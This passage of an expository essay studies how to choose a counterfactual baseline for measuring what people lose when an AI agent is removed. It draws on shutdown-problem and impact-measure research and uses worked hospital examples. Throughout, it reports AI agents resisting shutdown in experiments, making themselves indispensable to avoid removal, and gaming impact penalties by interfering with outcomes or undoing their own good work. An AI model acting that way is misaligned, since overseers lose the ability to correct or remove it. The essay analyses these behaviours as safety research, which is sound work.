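# Choosing the counterfactual baseline for measuring what humans lose when an AI agent is removed

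## Why the cost of removing an AI agent is measured, and why it needs a baseline

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts through tools such as a web browser, a code editor or a company's databases. The people responsible for an agent sometimes need to remove it, perhaps because it misbehaves or because they have found a better one. Its removal cost is how much worse off people are after the removal than they would be in a stated comparison world, called the baseline. Two lines of AI safety research are relevant to measuring this cost. The first is about the shutdown problem, which is how to build useful agents that let people turn them off. The second is about impact measures, which are formulas for how far an agent has changed its surroundings, used in training to discourage needless change. Few authors in either line treat removal cost as a quantity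 in its own right, so anyone who wants to measure it has to use their results on related questions.

### How an agent gains from being hard to do without

Most goals take time, and an agent makes no progress on them once someone switches it off. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) repeats computer scientist Stuart Russell's version of the point: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) develops it into three theorems about agents whose behaviour fits a set of preferences over possible futures. If those preferences meet some conditions for coherence, an agent that prefers its shutdown button to stay unpressed will try to keep it unpressed. An agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have a preference about the button. And an agent patient enough to be useful will make sacrifices early on to influence the button later,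 with more patient agents making larger sacrifices.

Patience matters a good deal for removal cost. Becoming indispensable fits the pattern of the patience theorem well, though it is not among the examples of interference Thornley gives, which are fairly direct (disabling the off-switch, making threats, copying oneself to new servers). The agent spends effort now taking over tasks while the alternatives lapse, and in return faces a lower chance of shutdown years later.

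An agent that makes itself indispensable can leave its off switch alone, because the person holding the switch will not want to use it. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) gives the clearest formal account. In its model, the agent acts, a human either requests shutdown or does not, the agent responds, and the human ends up with some utility *U*. The agent is *obedient* if it is certain to shut down on request. The human is *vigilant* if they request shutdown whenever they expect to do worse with the agent running than with it off. Obedience and vigilance together are not enough for control, because the agent can still avoid shutdown "by making itself indispensable to the human". Suppose the running agent leaves the human at −5, and has arranged matters so that switching it off would leave them at −20. A vigilant human makes no request and stays at −5, even though the agent is obedient.

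To close the loophole, Carey and Everitt add a third condition, *caution*, which requires that expected human utility be at least zero if the agent shuts down. They prove that an agent meeting all three conditions gives the human non-negative expected utility overall. Zero stands for a "neutral" level, and they note that any utility function can be shifted so that zero marks whatever level is required. The shift is mathematically harmless, but in practice someone has to pick the level before caution means anything, and picking it amounts to choosing a baseline.

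Overseers can find it hard to remove an AI agent even when it isn't scheming. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes an organisation that keeps legal authority over a system and physical access to it, but finds it increasingly hard to intervene because it has no workable alternative. Independent fallback systems, retained human expertise and rehearsed transitions lower the cost of interruption. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that governments face a similar problem, because the most visible costs of restraining AI grow as an economy comes to rely on it, even where the risks of carrying on are larger. People are also poor judges of their own dependence. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), a diary study of knowledge workers who went without language models, participants recognised how much they relied on the tools when they lost them, and some avoided tasks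 they had only ever done with a model's help. This is a reason to estimate removal cost before anyone needs to act on the estimate.

The obvious remedy is to penalize removal cost. If training subtracts from an agent's reward an amount that grows with the loss people would suffer at its removal, becoming indispensable no longer benefits the agent. Carey and Everitt come close to proposing this when they suggest that existing impact penalties could promote caution without a precise account of what the human values.

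### How strong the incentive is

Philosophers disagree about how much of this to expect from real agents. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, examines the claim that it is hard to build competent agents that would shut down on request when their actions would otherwise lead to an existential catastrophe, and finds that the standard arguments need large extra assumptions. For example, even if staying on would help an agent with some goal, it might not serve all the agent's goals taken together, which may include respect for human wishes. In a companion paper, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), Thorstad notes that money would help with many of his own aims, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank.

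A second objection is that Thornley's first theorem, in Thorstad's reading, describes an agent that nobody has yet asked to stop. A request to stop is evidence that carrying on may do serious harm, and an agent with any regard for human preferences will prefer honouring it to ignoring it. Thorstad's dog would rather eat what it finds on a walk, but drops it when told to. Thorstad also rejects a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, arguing that it treats training as placing no constraint on behaviour in unfamiliar situations.

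The most comprehensive experiment Thorstad considers is by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues. They warned models partway through a series of maths problems that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. The three most capable of the thirteen models resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. Instructing them to allow shutdown cut the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Thorstad replies that this is a single task with no serious harm at stake, and that most of the remaining resistance comes from one model.

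Much of this is persuasive, but the point about requests is weaker against indispensability than against button-tampering. An agent may be fully disposed to comply when asked, but that makes no difference if its overseers depend on it too much to ask. The point about goals still holds. Even if being indispensable would be useful to an agent, it doesn't follow that agents will seek it.

Two experiments from the autumn of 2026 add evidence for both sides. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted shutdown requests into recorded work sessions and gave seven models a way to verify who had sent them. Non-compliance was 0.8% on a set of software repair tasks, 3.6% on command-line tasks and 1.4% on real developers' sessions. These low rates support Thorstad's case, but some agents confirmed that a request was genuine and kept working, citing unfinished work. *SurvAIval* (Zhang,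 Li and colleagues, 2026) gave fifteen models decisions about themselves, such as whether to accept deletion or give up access. It counted an episode as self-preservation if the agent acted to prevent, delay or reverse its own shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining, even if it only protested mildly. The rate was 26.4% overall and ranged from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Most of the scenarios deliberately combine pressures to resist, so the overall rate does not indicate how often agents act this way in everyday use.

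In *SurvAIval*, a coding agent that had to uninstall itself and delete its memory showed self-preservation in 10% of episodes. The rate was 54% when the memory also held a free clinic's notes that existed nowhere else. Removal cost can therefore influence the agent as well as its overseers, and the motive need not be selfish, since most people would want somebody to save the notes first. In another experiment, making the work less likely to fail without the agent roughly halved the cases in which agents cited the task as their reason, to about 6% of episodes. Zhang and colleagues suggest a working fallback as one remedy for this kind of resistance. Neither experiment tested whether agents set out to make themselves indispensable, so the argument on that point still rests on theory.

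Thorstad also warns that remedies can make agents perform worse. He discusses agents trained to be neutral about how long they keep running. In one example, a small grid game lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses a button. An ordinary learner often presses the button and collects both coins, while a neutral agent takes the short game half the time and misses coins it could have collected. He calls such losses a safety tax. A removal-cost penalty could impose a heavy one, since people lose something whenever a useful agent is removed. Whether it does depends on what the penalty compares.

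### The general form of an impact penalty

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, wrote the basic idea as

$$U = u - \mu R,$$

where *u* is the agent's ordinary goal, *R* is a penalty for having a large impact, and *μ* sets how much the penalty matters. They wanted *u* to have an upper bound and *R* to have none, so that no gain on the task could pay for unlimited impact. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, gave a version for agents that learn step by step. At each time *t* the agent receives

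$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \cdot d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1}).$$

The first term is the task reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$. In the second term, $s_{t+1}$ is the resulting state, $s'_{t+1}$ is the baseline state, *d* measures how far the resulting state deviates from the baseline, and *β* weights that deviation.

The weight *β* lets the agent take some irreversible actions and not others. Krakovna and colleagues describe one agent that could save a little time by walking through a vase and another that has to break eggs to make an omelette. A ban on all irreversible actions would rule out the omelette, however much anyone wanted it. With a suitable *β*, the penalty is larger than the benefit of saving a few seconds but smaller than the reward for the omelette.

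Krakovna and colleagues' main contribution is to treat the baseline and the deviation measure as separate choices, each of which can go wrong in its own way. One simple deviation measure is how hard it is to get back to the baseline state. Under this measure, any irreversible act gets the maximum penalty, so an agent that has broken one vase has no reason to spare the rest. Their alternative, relative reachability, averages over all states how much harder each has become to reach than it would be from the baseline, so the penalty grows with the damage. A designer must also decide which differences count. A one-sided rule, max(*x*, 0), counts only losses relative to the baseline, while an absolute rule, |*x*|, counts every change.

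Removal cost fits this template if human welfare replaces reachability, a step that Krakovna and colleagues do not take. The baseline is then the world in which people would have been better off, and the deviation measure turns the gap into a penalty. The choice of rule matters here too, because an absolute rule gives the same penalty to an agent whose departure would leave people better off than in the baseline as to one whose departure would leave them worse off by the same amount.

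Many baselines also need a definition of doing nothing. Krakovna and colleagues use a *no-op*, an action with the same effect as the agent being off for one time step. This is convenient, but being off for one step is much less than being removed. A hospital might not notice if its scheduling agent paused for a second, but it might be in serious trouble if the agent never came back.

### Why the starting state is a poor baseline

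The most natural baseline is the world as it was when the agent started work. It requires no forecast or imagined history, and it works well when only the agent causes change. Krakovna and colleagues built a small grid world to show what happens when other things cause change too. In a sushi restaurant, a dish sits on a conveyor belt that moves one square to the right after every action the agent takes, and a customer at the end of the belt will eat the dish. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square and can get there in the same number of steps whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt, so the task gives it no reason to touch the dish.

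Measured from the starting state, however, the eaten dish is an irreversible change, and the agent is penalised although the customer did the eating. The agent can avoid the penalty by taking the sushi away, and trained agents did so. On a scale where 1 is the best behaviour and 0 is interference, an agent with no penalty scored 0.8. Agents with a starting-state baseline scored 0 under relative reachability, and also under a related measure that tracks how well the agent could pursue a range of other rewards, even with the best of the eight values of *β* that Krakovna and colleagues tried. Agents scored close to 1 when the penalty compared the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, either from the start or only at its latest step. The simple measure of whether the agent could get back to the baseline did not cause interference, but only because the starting state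 was out of reach whatever the agent did, so the penalty stayed at its maximum and had no influence on behaviour.

Measuring removal cost against the starting state would have the same fault. Suppose a town's water utility puts an agent in charge of its pumps, and over the next three years two experienced operators retire, as they would have without the agent. Switching the agent off now leaves the town worse off than on the day the agent arrived, partly because nobody remembers how to set the pumps by hand. This measure attributes the whole loss to the agent, so an agent trained on it gains by keeping the operators from retiring. The measure can also understate the loss. If the town has prospered for unrelated reasons, its residents may be better off after a switch-off than they were three years ago, and the measure will show no loss even if the agent has removed every manual control.

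### Informing a decision and shaping behaviour

How much such errors matter depends on what the figure is for. An overseer deciding whether to switch the agent off needs to know what will happen if it is switched off and what will happen if it stays on. The loss of the retired operators counts in full for that decision, because the town will have to do without them regardless of why they left. The overseer also needs an estimate of the harm from leaving the agent on. Conitzer notes that people may be tempted to keep enjoying an agent's benefits when they ought to shut it down, and presenting the removal cost without that estimate would strengthen the temptation.

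In training, by contrast, what matters most is whether the agent is responsible for the dependence. A penalty can teach an agent to avoid creating dependence only if it applies to dependence the agent has created, so it should exclude the retirements. Errors also do more damage in training. A mistaken estimate may lead an overseer to make one bad decision, whereas an agent under training will shape its behaviour around the mistake, as the sushi agents did. Carey and Everitt raise a further difficulty with their own condition of caution, which refers to the human's true utility function. Designers who had that function could simply build an agent to maximise it, so a training penalty has to use a proxy.

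Suppose an AI agent has improved people's lives every year, and removing it would return them to exactly where they would have been had nobody deployed it. They would lose a great deal relative to a future in which it keeps running, but nothing relative to a world that never had it. A penalty based on the first comparison would penalize the agent for having been useful, while one based on the second would not penalize it, even though the person deciding whether to shut it down faces the same prospect in either case. Measuring how much worse off people would be therefore requires first choosing which world to compare against.

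## Setting up the comparison: which worlds to compare

Four quantities cover the comparisons that matter for removal cost. Each is the expected welfare of the same group of people over the same future period, which starts on the day when somebody could remove the agent:

- $V_{\text{on}}$, if the agent continues;
- $V_{\text{off}}$, if its owners switch it off now;
- $V_{\text{phase}}$, if they phase it out on a fixed schedule;
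- $V_{\text{never}}$, if nobody had ever deployed it.

$V_{\text{never}}$ also covers only that future period, not the years the agent has already worked. Any good the agent did in those years therefore counts only if it lasts, for instance as a well-kept database or better-trained staff.

$V_{\text{on}}$, $V_{\text{off}}$ and $V_{\text{phase}}$ are forecasts of futures that can still happen, while $V_{\text{never}}$ describes one that deployment ruled out. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) draws this distinction in its review of impact measures. Its "future inaction" baseline, the closest in that literature to $V_{\text{off}}$, is a world where the agent stops acting from now on, and estimating it requires only causal reasoning. Estimating a world where the agent never acted requires counterfactual reasoning, because that world depends on a past that did not happen.

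A world with an idle agent can differ from a world with no agent, because an agent's presence alone can change things. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that Armstrong and Levinstein's baseline was a world where nobody had deployed the AI, whereas later authors used a world where the AI is present and does nothing. A hospital that installs a scheduling agent, for example, may dismiss its human schedulers before the agent has drawn up any rotas. If the agent then did nothing from its first day, the hospital would still be short of schedulers, whereas in the world of $V_{\text{never}}$ the schedulers would have kept their jobs.

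### Three choices

The loss from removing an agent is one of these quantities minus another, so stating it requires two choices. The first is the *reference world*, which is the world we compare removal with. It can be the world where the agent continues or the one where nobody deployed it. The second is the *removal mode*, which is whether the agent is shut off immediately or phased out on a schedule. These choices give four possible losses, and an overseer who only wants to know how much people would lose from a decision needs only these four.

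What humans lose if the agent is removed is a property of a situation, but a training penalty has to apply to something the agent did, so the designer must also decide what to compare each of the agent's acts with. In the general penalty formula, this is the choice of baseline state, which Lindner and colleagues write as a function, $b(s_0, s_{t-1}, t)$. The function uses either the starting state $s_0$ and the time elapsed, or the previous state $s_{t-1}$.

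Suppose the scheduling agent stops keeping a paper copy of the rota, so the hospital would lose 30 instead of 28 if the agent were removed. If the penalty compares this act with doing nothing that week, it applies to the increase of 2. If it compares the hospital with one where the agent has done nothing since the start, and an idle agent would have caused no dependence, it applies to all 30. The reference world and the removal mode are the same in both cases.

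The alternative can be an action other than doing nothing. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines harm at each time step by comparing the outcomes of two actions, and *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) measures the harm of a decision relative to a baseline decision. For the hospital agent, a sensible alternative might be to draw up the same rota and print it.

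### Splitting the cost in two

Adding and subtracting $V_{\text{never}}$ gives an identity that separates two things people lose at a switch-off:

$$V_{\text{on}} - V_{\text{off}} = (V_{\text{on}} - V_{\text{never}}) + (V_{\text{never}} - V_{\text{off}}).$$

The first bracket is how much better off people are with the agent than if it had never existed. The second is the *dependence loss*, how much worse off they are after a switch-off than if the agent had never existed. A penalty on the left-hand side applies to both brackets, so it also penalizes the agent for being useful, which a penalty on the dependence loss alone would not do.

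Either bracket can be negative. In the example from Carey and Everitt, a human is at −5 with the agent running and would be at −20 with it off. If we take the paper's neutral level of zero as $V_{\text{never}}$, the 15 lost by removing the agent is the sum of an advantage of −5 and a dependence loss of 20. The human would have been better off if they had never had the agent, but switching it off now would leave them even worse off.

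### Three agents in one hospital

Suppose a hospital has an AI agent that schedules its staff and operating theatres, and its managers are planning for the next three years. A year without any agent is worth 100 to patients and staff, so $V_{\text{never}}$ is 300. The figures are invented, though studies of people who lost access to AI give some idea of real ones, and they describe three different agents the hospital might have.

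Agent A is worth 130 a year to the hospital while it runs, or 390 over three years. It has also made itself hard to replace by keeping the schedule in a form that only it can use, and the people who once did the work have forgotten how. If the managers switch it off at once, the hospital gets 80 in the first year, 90 in the second and 100 in the third, for a total of 270. If they phase it out, staff relearn the work while the agent still covers part of it, and the total is 315.

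Agent B is just as useful while it runs, but it also keeps plain records and teaches the staff. The hospital gets 315 after a switch-off, slightly more than if B had never come, and 330 after a phase-out. Agent C makes no difference.

| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| $V_{\text{on}}$ | 390 | 390 | 300 |
| $V_{\text{off}}$ | 270 | 315 | 300 |
| $V_{\text{phase}}$ | 315 | 330 | 300 |
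| $V_{\text{never}}$ | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Switch-off against continuation, $V_{\text{on}} - V_{\text{off}}$ | 120 | 75 | 0 |
| Phase-out against continuation, $V_{\text{on}} - V_{\text{phase}}$ | 75 | 60 | 0 |
| Switch-off against never deployed, $V_{\text{never}} - V_{\text{off}}$ | 30 | −15 | 0 |
| Phase-out against never deployed, $V_{\text{never}} - V_{\text{phase}}$ | −15 | −30 | 0 |

When removal is compared with continuation, the useless agent C ranks best. Removing B shows a loss of 75, even though the hospital is better off for having had it. When a switch-off is compared with a world without the agent, B ranks first, C second and A last, which is roughly the order we would want from a measure of dependence. Comparing a phase-out with the same world moves A ahead of C. A is no easier to replace than before, but $V_{\text{phase}}$ includes the work the agent still does during the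 phase-out, and here that work outweighs the damage.

B does better than A in every row, by 45 for a switch-off and 15 for a phase-out. The reference world doesn't affect this gap, because A and B have the same advantage of 90 over never having had an agent, so changing the reference world shifts both losses by 90. The choice of reference world does matter when comparing either of them with C, because it determines whether an agent's usefulness counts against it.

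This could distort training. Suppose an agent's task reward equals $V_{\text{on}}$ and training subtracts *β* times the removal cost. If that cost is measured by comparing switch-off with continuation, A scores 390 − 120*β* and C scores 300, so C overtakes A once *β* exceeds 0.75 and B once it exceeds 1.2. This is Thorstad's safety tax at its worst, since the penalty favours an agent that does nothing for anybody. If training penalises the dependence loss instead, A stays ahead of C until *β* reaches 3, and C never overtakes B.

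The deviation measure can cancel the benefit of choosing the right worlds to compare. When a phase-out is compared with a world without the agent, a one-sided rule gives all three agents a penalty of zero, so A has no reason to change. An absolute rule gives A a penalty of 15 and B a penalty of 30 on the same row, so B gets the largest penalty.

### A loss, or a return to normal?

When the managers switch off agent B, the hospital is either 75 down or 15 up, depending on the baseline. Attempts to define harm have long faced the same difficulty of deciding whether ending a benefit is a loss or only a return to normal. Most definitions start from the counterfactual comparative account, on which an event harms a person if she would have been better off without it. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) turns this account into a formula that compares what someone did with a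 *default action*. In the paper's example, Alice does not give Bob a set of golf clubs that he would have liked. If she has no obligation to him, the default is that he gets no clubs, and she has only failed to benefit him. If she is a clerk in a golf shop and he has already paid, the default is that she hands them over, and she has harmed him. Richens and colleagues leave the choice of default to whoever asks the question, much as a researcher running a drug trial has to choose what to compare the drug with.

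*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) defines harm using a default level of welfare instead of a default action. An event harms someone if it leaves them below the default level and causes that outcome rather than a better one. A customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters rely on tips, but not in a European country where nobody expects tips. Beckers and colleagues give no general method for choosing the default, and they expect reasonable people to disagree about it.

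One of their cases resembles the choice of reference world. A hospital uses an AI system to read brain scans, the system overlooks an operable tumour, and the patient dies. The family and the hospital agree that a human would probably have caught it. The family compares what happened with a world without the system and says the patient was harmed. The hospital answers that the system is more accurate than people overall, so the only fair comparison is with other outcomes that could occur under a policy of using it.

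A default action and a default level can give different answers when removal is standard policy. Suppose a hospital switches off every agent after three years. If that policy is the default action, switching off agent A counts as harmless because it is being compared with itself. Beckers and colleagues raise this objection with the example of a doctor who prescribes a standard medicine and sets off a rare and severe allergic reaction. The doctor has clearly harmed the patient, but the obvious default is to prescribe that same medicine. Richens and colleagues reply that the prescription does count as harmful if the default is "no treatment". That is a fair answer, but it makes the result depend heavily on which default action is chosen. With a default level, both cases would count as harm, but someone would have to justify the level.

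The companion paper, *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022), puts a number on harm. If *d* is the default level, $u(o)$ the welfare people end up with and $u(o')$ what they would have had under an alternative, the harm is

$$\max\big(0,\ \min(d,\, u(o')) - u(o)\big).$$

This is easy to apply to switching off an agent, though Beckers and colleagues do not do so. The outcome is $V_{\text{off}}$ and the best alternative is $V_{\text{on}}$. If the default is what the hospital would have had without any agent, *d* is 300, and a switch-off causes a harm of 30 with agent A and none with agent B. If the default is that the agent keeps running, *d* is 390, and the harm is 120 with A and 75 with B. The two reference worlds correspond to two values of *d*, which could also take any value between them.

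People may change the default without noticing. In another of Beckers and colleagues' examples, a doctor chooses between a medicine that keeps a patient stable, with welfare 0.5, and surgery that brings a full cure, with welfare 1, but kills with a small probability *p*. For a patient who expects full health, the default is 1. The medicine then does 0.5 of harm and the surgery does an expected harm of *p*, so surgery is better. A patient who has taken the medicine for years may regard 0.5 as normal. With that default, the medicine does no harm and the surgery does an expected harm of 0.5*p*, so the medicine is better.

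There is survey evidence that people's sense of normal moves in this way. For *Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking*, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1986) telephoned residents of Toronto and Vancouver and asked them to judge companies that changed their prices or pay. When a company with slower business cut wages by 10%, 61% of respondents called it unfair. Only 20% did when it dropped a 10% annual bonus instead, although in both versions the workers' incomes had been about average for the community. They add that any stable state of affairs tends to become accepted in time, in the sense that alternatives no longer come readily to mind. They were describing judgments about the fairness of pay and prices, and do not claim that those judgments are right.

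If the same holds for AI agents, the hospital's staff may treat 300 as normal in the first month and 390 by the third year. The harm of switching off agent A would then appear to grow from 30 to 120, even if none of the four worlds had changed. This is a reason to write down the reference world before deployment. Kahneman and colleagues also found that the latest terms become the reference unless they were explicitly temporary, so a hospital that introduces an agent as a trial may find it easier to remove the agent later.

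*Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid* (McMahan, 1993) offers a test that does not depend on what people are used to. When someone dies because aid is withdrawn, the withdrawal counts as killing if the aid was complete and self-sustaining, and as letting die if it still needed further contributions from the giver. By analogy, the daily work of agents A and B is aid in progress, and stopping it means ceasing to help. B's records are complete, so deleting them along with the agent would take something from the hospital. A definition of $V_{\text{off}}$ therefore has to specify what stays behind. McMahan's test does not cover A's dependence loss of 30, because the hospital incurred that loss while A was running, as its staff forgot how to do the work.

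### Horizon, population and replacement

The four quantities have no definite values until someone specifies how far ahead to look, whose welfare to count, and what could replace the agent.

The *horizon* changes how much of the measured loss comes from dependence. Over one year, switching off agent A loses 50 against continuation, and 20 of that is dependence loss. Over three years the figures are 120 and 30. If the agent would have stayed worth 130 a year and the recovered hospital stays at 100, the ten-year figures are 330 and 30. The dependence loss stops growing once the hospital has recovered, while the lost benefit grows by 30 every year. Over a long horizon, the loss against continuation therefore mostly measures the agent's usefulness, while a short horizon misses damage that comes late. Naiff and Goel raise the same problem for impact measures, where the comparison has to run long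 enough to catch an action's delayed effects. For a phase-out, the horizon should also extend well past the end of the schedule, or the figure will include the agent's help and leave out the time when people have to manage without it.

The *population* has to be the same in every world. If the hospital counts only its current staff, the total leaves out whatever was lost by the schedulers who left when the agent arrived. Even when everyone is included, benefits to some people can hide harms to others. Richens and colleagues prove that the difference in expected welfare between an action and the default equals the action's expected benefit minus its expected harm. Their example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% and does nothing for the rest, and another cures 80% and kills 20%. Survival is 80% either way, but the second treatment kills some patients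 who would have lived without it, and they make up 10% of all patients. In the same way, agent B's dependence loss of −15 could be a benefit of 25 to patients and a harm of 10 to the staff. Beckers and colleagues would also add a penalty when the average harm to some identifiable group exceeds the average for everybody by a set margin.

It may be tempting to skip the welfare scale and simply count how many people each option leaves worse off. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, show why this fails with more than two options. They imagine three ways to handle latent tuberculosis:

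- With no treatment, a sixth of patients die and the rest stay as they are.
- Strong antibiotics cure half of them, with side effects, and leave the other half with a highly resistant strain.
- Weak antibiotics cure a sixth without side effects and leave the rest with a less resistant strain.

At least half of patients do better on the strong drug than on nothing, and at least half do better on the weak drug than on the strong one. Yet at least two thirds do worse on the weak drug than on nothing, so these comparisons produce a circular ranking. Expected welfare avoids this because it gives each option a single number. (If the six outcomes score from 1 to 6, each option has an expected welfare of 3.5.) With four worlds to compare, avoiding circular rankings is a good reason to define the *V* quantities as expected welfare.

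A *replacement* can greatly change the measured loss. Suppose another agent, as good as A, becomes available a year after the switch-off. $V_{\text{off}}$ is then 80 + 130 + 130 = 340, and the loss against continuation falls from 120 to 50. An assumption about replacements has to apply in every world where it could hold, and a hospital that had never had A could have bought the new agent too. $V_{\text{never}}$ therefore rises from 300 to 100 + 130 + 130 = 360, and the dependence loss is 20, which is the shortfall in the first year. Leaving $V_{\text{never}}$ at 300 would give a dependence loss of −40, wrongly implying that the hospital was better off having had A and lost it than never having had it.

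It is harder to say what would have filled A's place in the past. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* discusses a proposal that someone does harm, rather than merely allows it, if the harm would not have happened without them. Howard-Snyder's counterexample is Franz, an SS officer who tortures a man to death. Had Franz stayed at home, his colleague Hans would have done the same at the same time, so the test absurdly implies that Franz only allowed the death.

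A rival product could fill the same role as Hans. Suppose that without A the hospital would have bought another agent that was just as useful and just as hard to replace. If the managers would also switch that agent off today, $V_{\text{never}}$ is 270 and A's dependence loss is zero. If it would still be running, $V_{\text{never}}$ is 390 and the loss is 120. Measuring $V_{\text{never}}$ in a world where no AI agent does the job avoids both results and brings the loss back to 30. That world may be hard to describe, though, if every comparable hospital already has such an agent.

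## Comparing with a world where the agent was never deployed

Measuring against $V_{\text{never}}$ is attractive mainly because it excludes the effects of anything that would have happened without the agent, such as the retirements at the water utility. To use this baseline, a designer has to describe a hypothetical world precisely enough to estimate its value, and decide how to treat the good an agent has done.

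### A signal that almost always gets through

In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein define the no-agent world as one where the signal that turns the AI on never arrives. The signal has to pass through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. X is the event that the signal gets through, and not-X is the event that the gas blocks it. The AI's impact is the difference between the world given X and the world given not-X.

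People who have built an AI will want to use it, so X should be almost certain. But not-X must still be possible, because nobody can work out what to expect given an event of probability zero. The gas gives not-X a tiny probability, which is enough because what we should expect given not-X does not depend on how likely not-X was.

The randomness of the gas also helps. Armstrong and Levinstein use ordinary conditional probability for simplicity, and note that a causal counterfactual may be better for studying what the AI causes. With a random gas, the two should nearly agree. They can differ when managers decide whether to deploy. A hospital may turn down an agent because it is short of money, so a forecast based on hospitals without agents could describe a poorer hospital than the one in question. That forecast would set $V_{\text{never}}$ too low and understate the dependence loss.

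The worlds given X and not-X will differ in countless ways that nobody cares about, so Armstrong and Levinstein look for measures that ignore trivial differences. One compares millions or billions of varied readings, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, leaving out any that the AI affects simply by being on, such as its own electricity use. Another takes a large set $\mathcal{U}$ of utility functions, chosen to cover whatever people may care about. In a simplified form, the penalty is the biggest difference the AI makes to any of them:

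$$R = \max_{u' \in \mathcal{U}} \big|\,\mathbb{E}(u' \mid X) - \mathbb{E}(u' \mid \neg X)\,\big|.$$

If human welfare *W* is the only function in the set, the second expectation is $V_{\text{never}}$. But the first describes a world where the AI is running, so *R* is the gap between $V_{\text{on}}$ and $V_{\text{never}}$. That gap can be zero when dependence is severe. Suppose an agent schedules operating theatres exactly as well as the staff used to, and the staff forget how. Patients do as well as they would have without it, until someone turns it off. To measure dependence, we have to compare not-X with X followed by a switch-off:

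$$V_{\text{never}} - V_{\text{off}} = \mathbb{E}(W \mid \neg X) - \mathbb{E}(W \mid X,\ \text{switched off now}).$$

### An absent agent and an idle one

Later work mostly replaced not-X with something easier to simulate. Krakovna and colleagues use the *initial inaction baseline*, the state that would have resulted had the agent taken the no-op at every step since the start. This baseline can be badly misleading when the agent takes over a job that somebody was already doing. Lindner and colleagues describe an agent that takes control of a moving car from a human driver. Without the agent, the human would have kept driving. If the agent takes control and then does nothing, the car will probably crash, and almost any agent looks good compared with that outcome.

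Some environments also lack a no-op, an action that does nothing. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) point out in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* that "switched off" is hard to write as a policy in these environments.

Armstrong and Levinstein deal with the effects of the AI's presence by sealing it in a box, so that people cannot tell whether it is active. Any visible difference between the two worlds then comes from its decisions. A hospital could not do this, because its staff need to know whether they have an agent to rely on. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) offers a neater solution, a model with one set of transition probabilities for each action the agent can take and a separate set for a world with no agent, in which people carry on with their lives.

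The agent should be absent from the world that $V_{\text{never}}$ measures. Comparing with an idle agent may still be fairer in training, because that comparison leaves out losses the agent's actions didn't cause, such as the dismissal of the human schedulers.

Marklund and colleagues also offer a way to judge whether a loss is large. They set the no-agent value $V^{\emptyset}$ against an "orthogonal" value $V^{\perp}$, the value of a course of events unrelated to anything people want. Performance *V* is *η*-catastrophic if

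$$V \le \eta V^{\perp} + (1-\eta)V^{\emptyset},$$

so *η* is the share of the drop from one value to the other. They apply this to an agent's expected performance, but it could also describe the aftermath of a switch-off. If a hospital in complete disorder is worth 0, switching off agent A, which leaves 270 where there would have been 300, takes the hospital a tenth of the way there.

### Undoing good work

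An absolute rule counts improvements as impact, just as it counts damage. Armstrong and Levinstein would rather limit only negative impact, but they see no way to define it in advance. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalized by how much the mass of waste it releases differs from that of an idle plant. The AI will choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a larger mass of harmless oxygen. The penalty would also discourage it from capturing carbon dioxide, even if it found a free way to do so.

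An agent may also have a reason to reverse an improvement it has already made. Krakovna and colleagues built a small environment to test for this. A vase on a conveyor belt will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. The agent should rescue the vase and then leave it alone. But the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase deviates from the baseline and can bring a penalty at every later step of the 20-step episode. The agent does best by taking the vase off, collecting the points and putting the vase back on the belt to break. They call this behavior *offsetting*.

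With the initial inaction baseline, every absolute rule tested led to offsetting, while one-sided rules had mixed results. Relative reachability avoided offsetting when it counted only whether a state could still be reached, because taking a vase off a belt is reversible and so brought no penalty. When it also counted how many steps it took to reach each state, the agent offset the rescue by putting the vase back on the belt. A one-sided rule on welfare should be safer, since rescuing a vase makes nobody worse off.

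The hospital's agent B would have the same incentive, because an absolute rule penalises it for leaving the hospital 15 above $V_{\text{never}}$. It could avoid the penalty by deleting its plain records until $V_{\text{off}}$ fell to 300.

The danger grows as the agent's work gets older. Naiff and Goel point out that an agent may have made large changes before anyone gave it a low-impact objective, and that reversing old changes can do severe harm because people have since made decisions based on them. If a hospital added an absolute penalty in an agent's third year, the agent would have a reason to start undoing its earlier work, which other departments had come to use.

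Some designers have avoided this baseline because of such problems. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025), for instance, uses a penalty that compares each action with doing nothing at that moment and counts only negative effects. The evidence on offsetting comes from reinforcement learning in toy environments. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers working on agents built on language models have mostly looked at unwanted side effects when evaluating models. It is therefore unclear how readily such agents would learn to offset.

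### Rewarding the task for staying done

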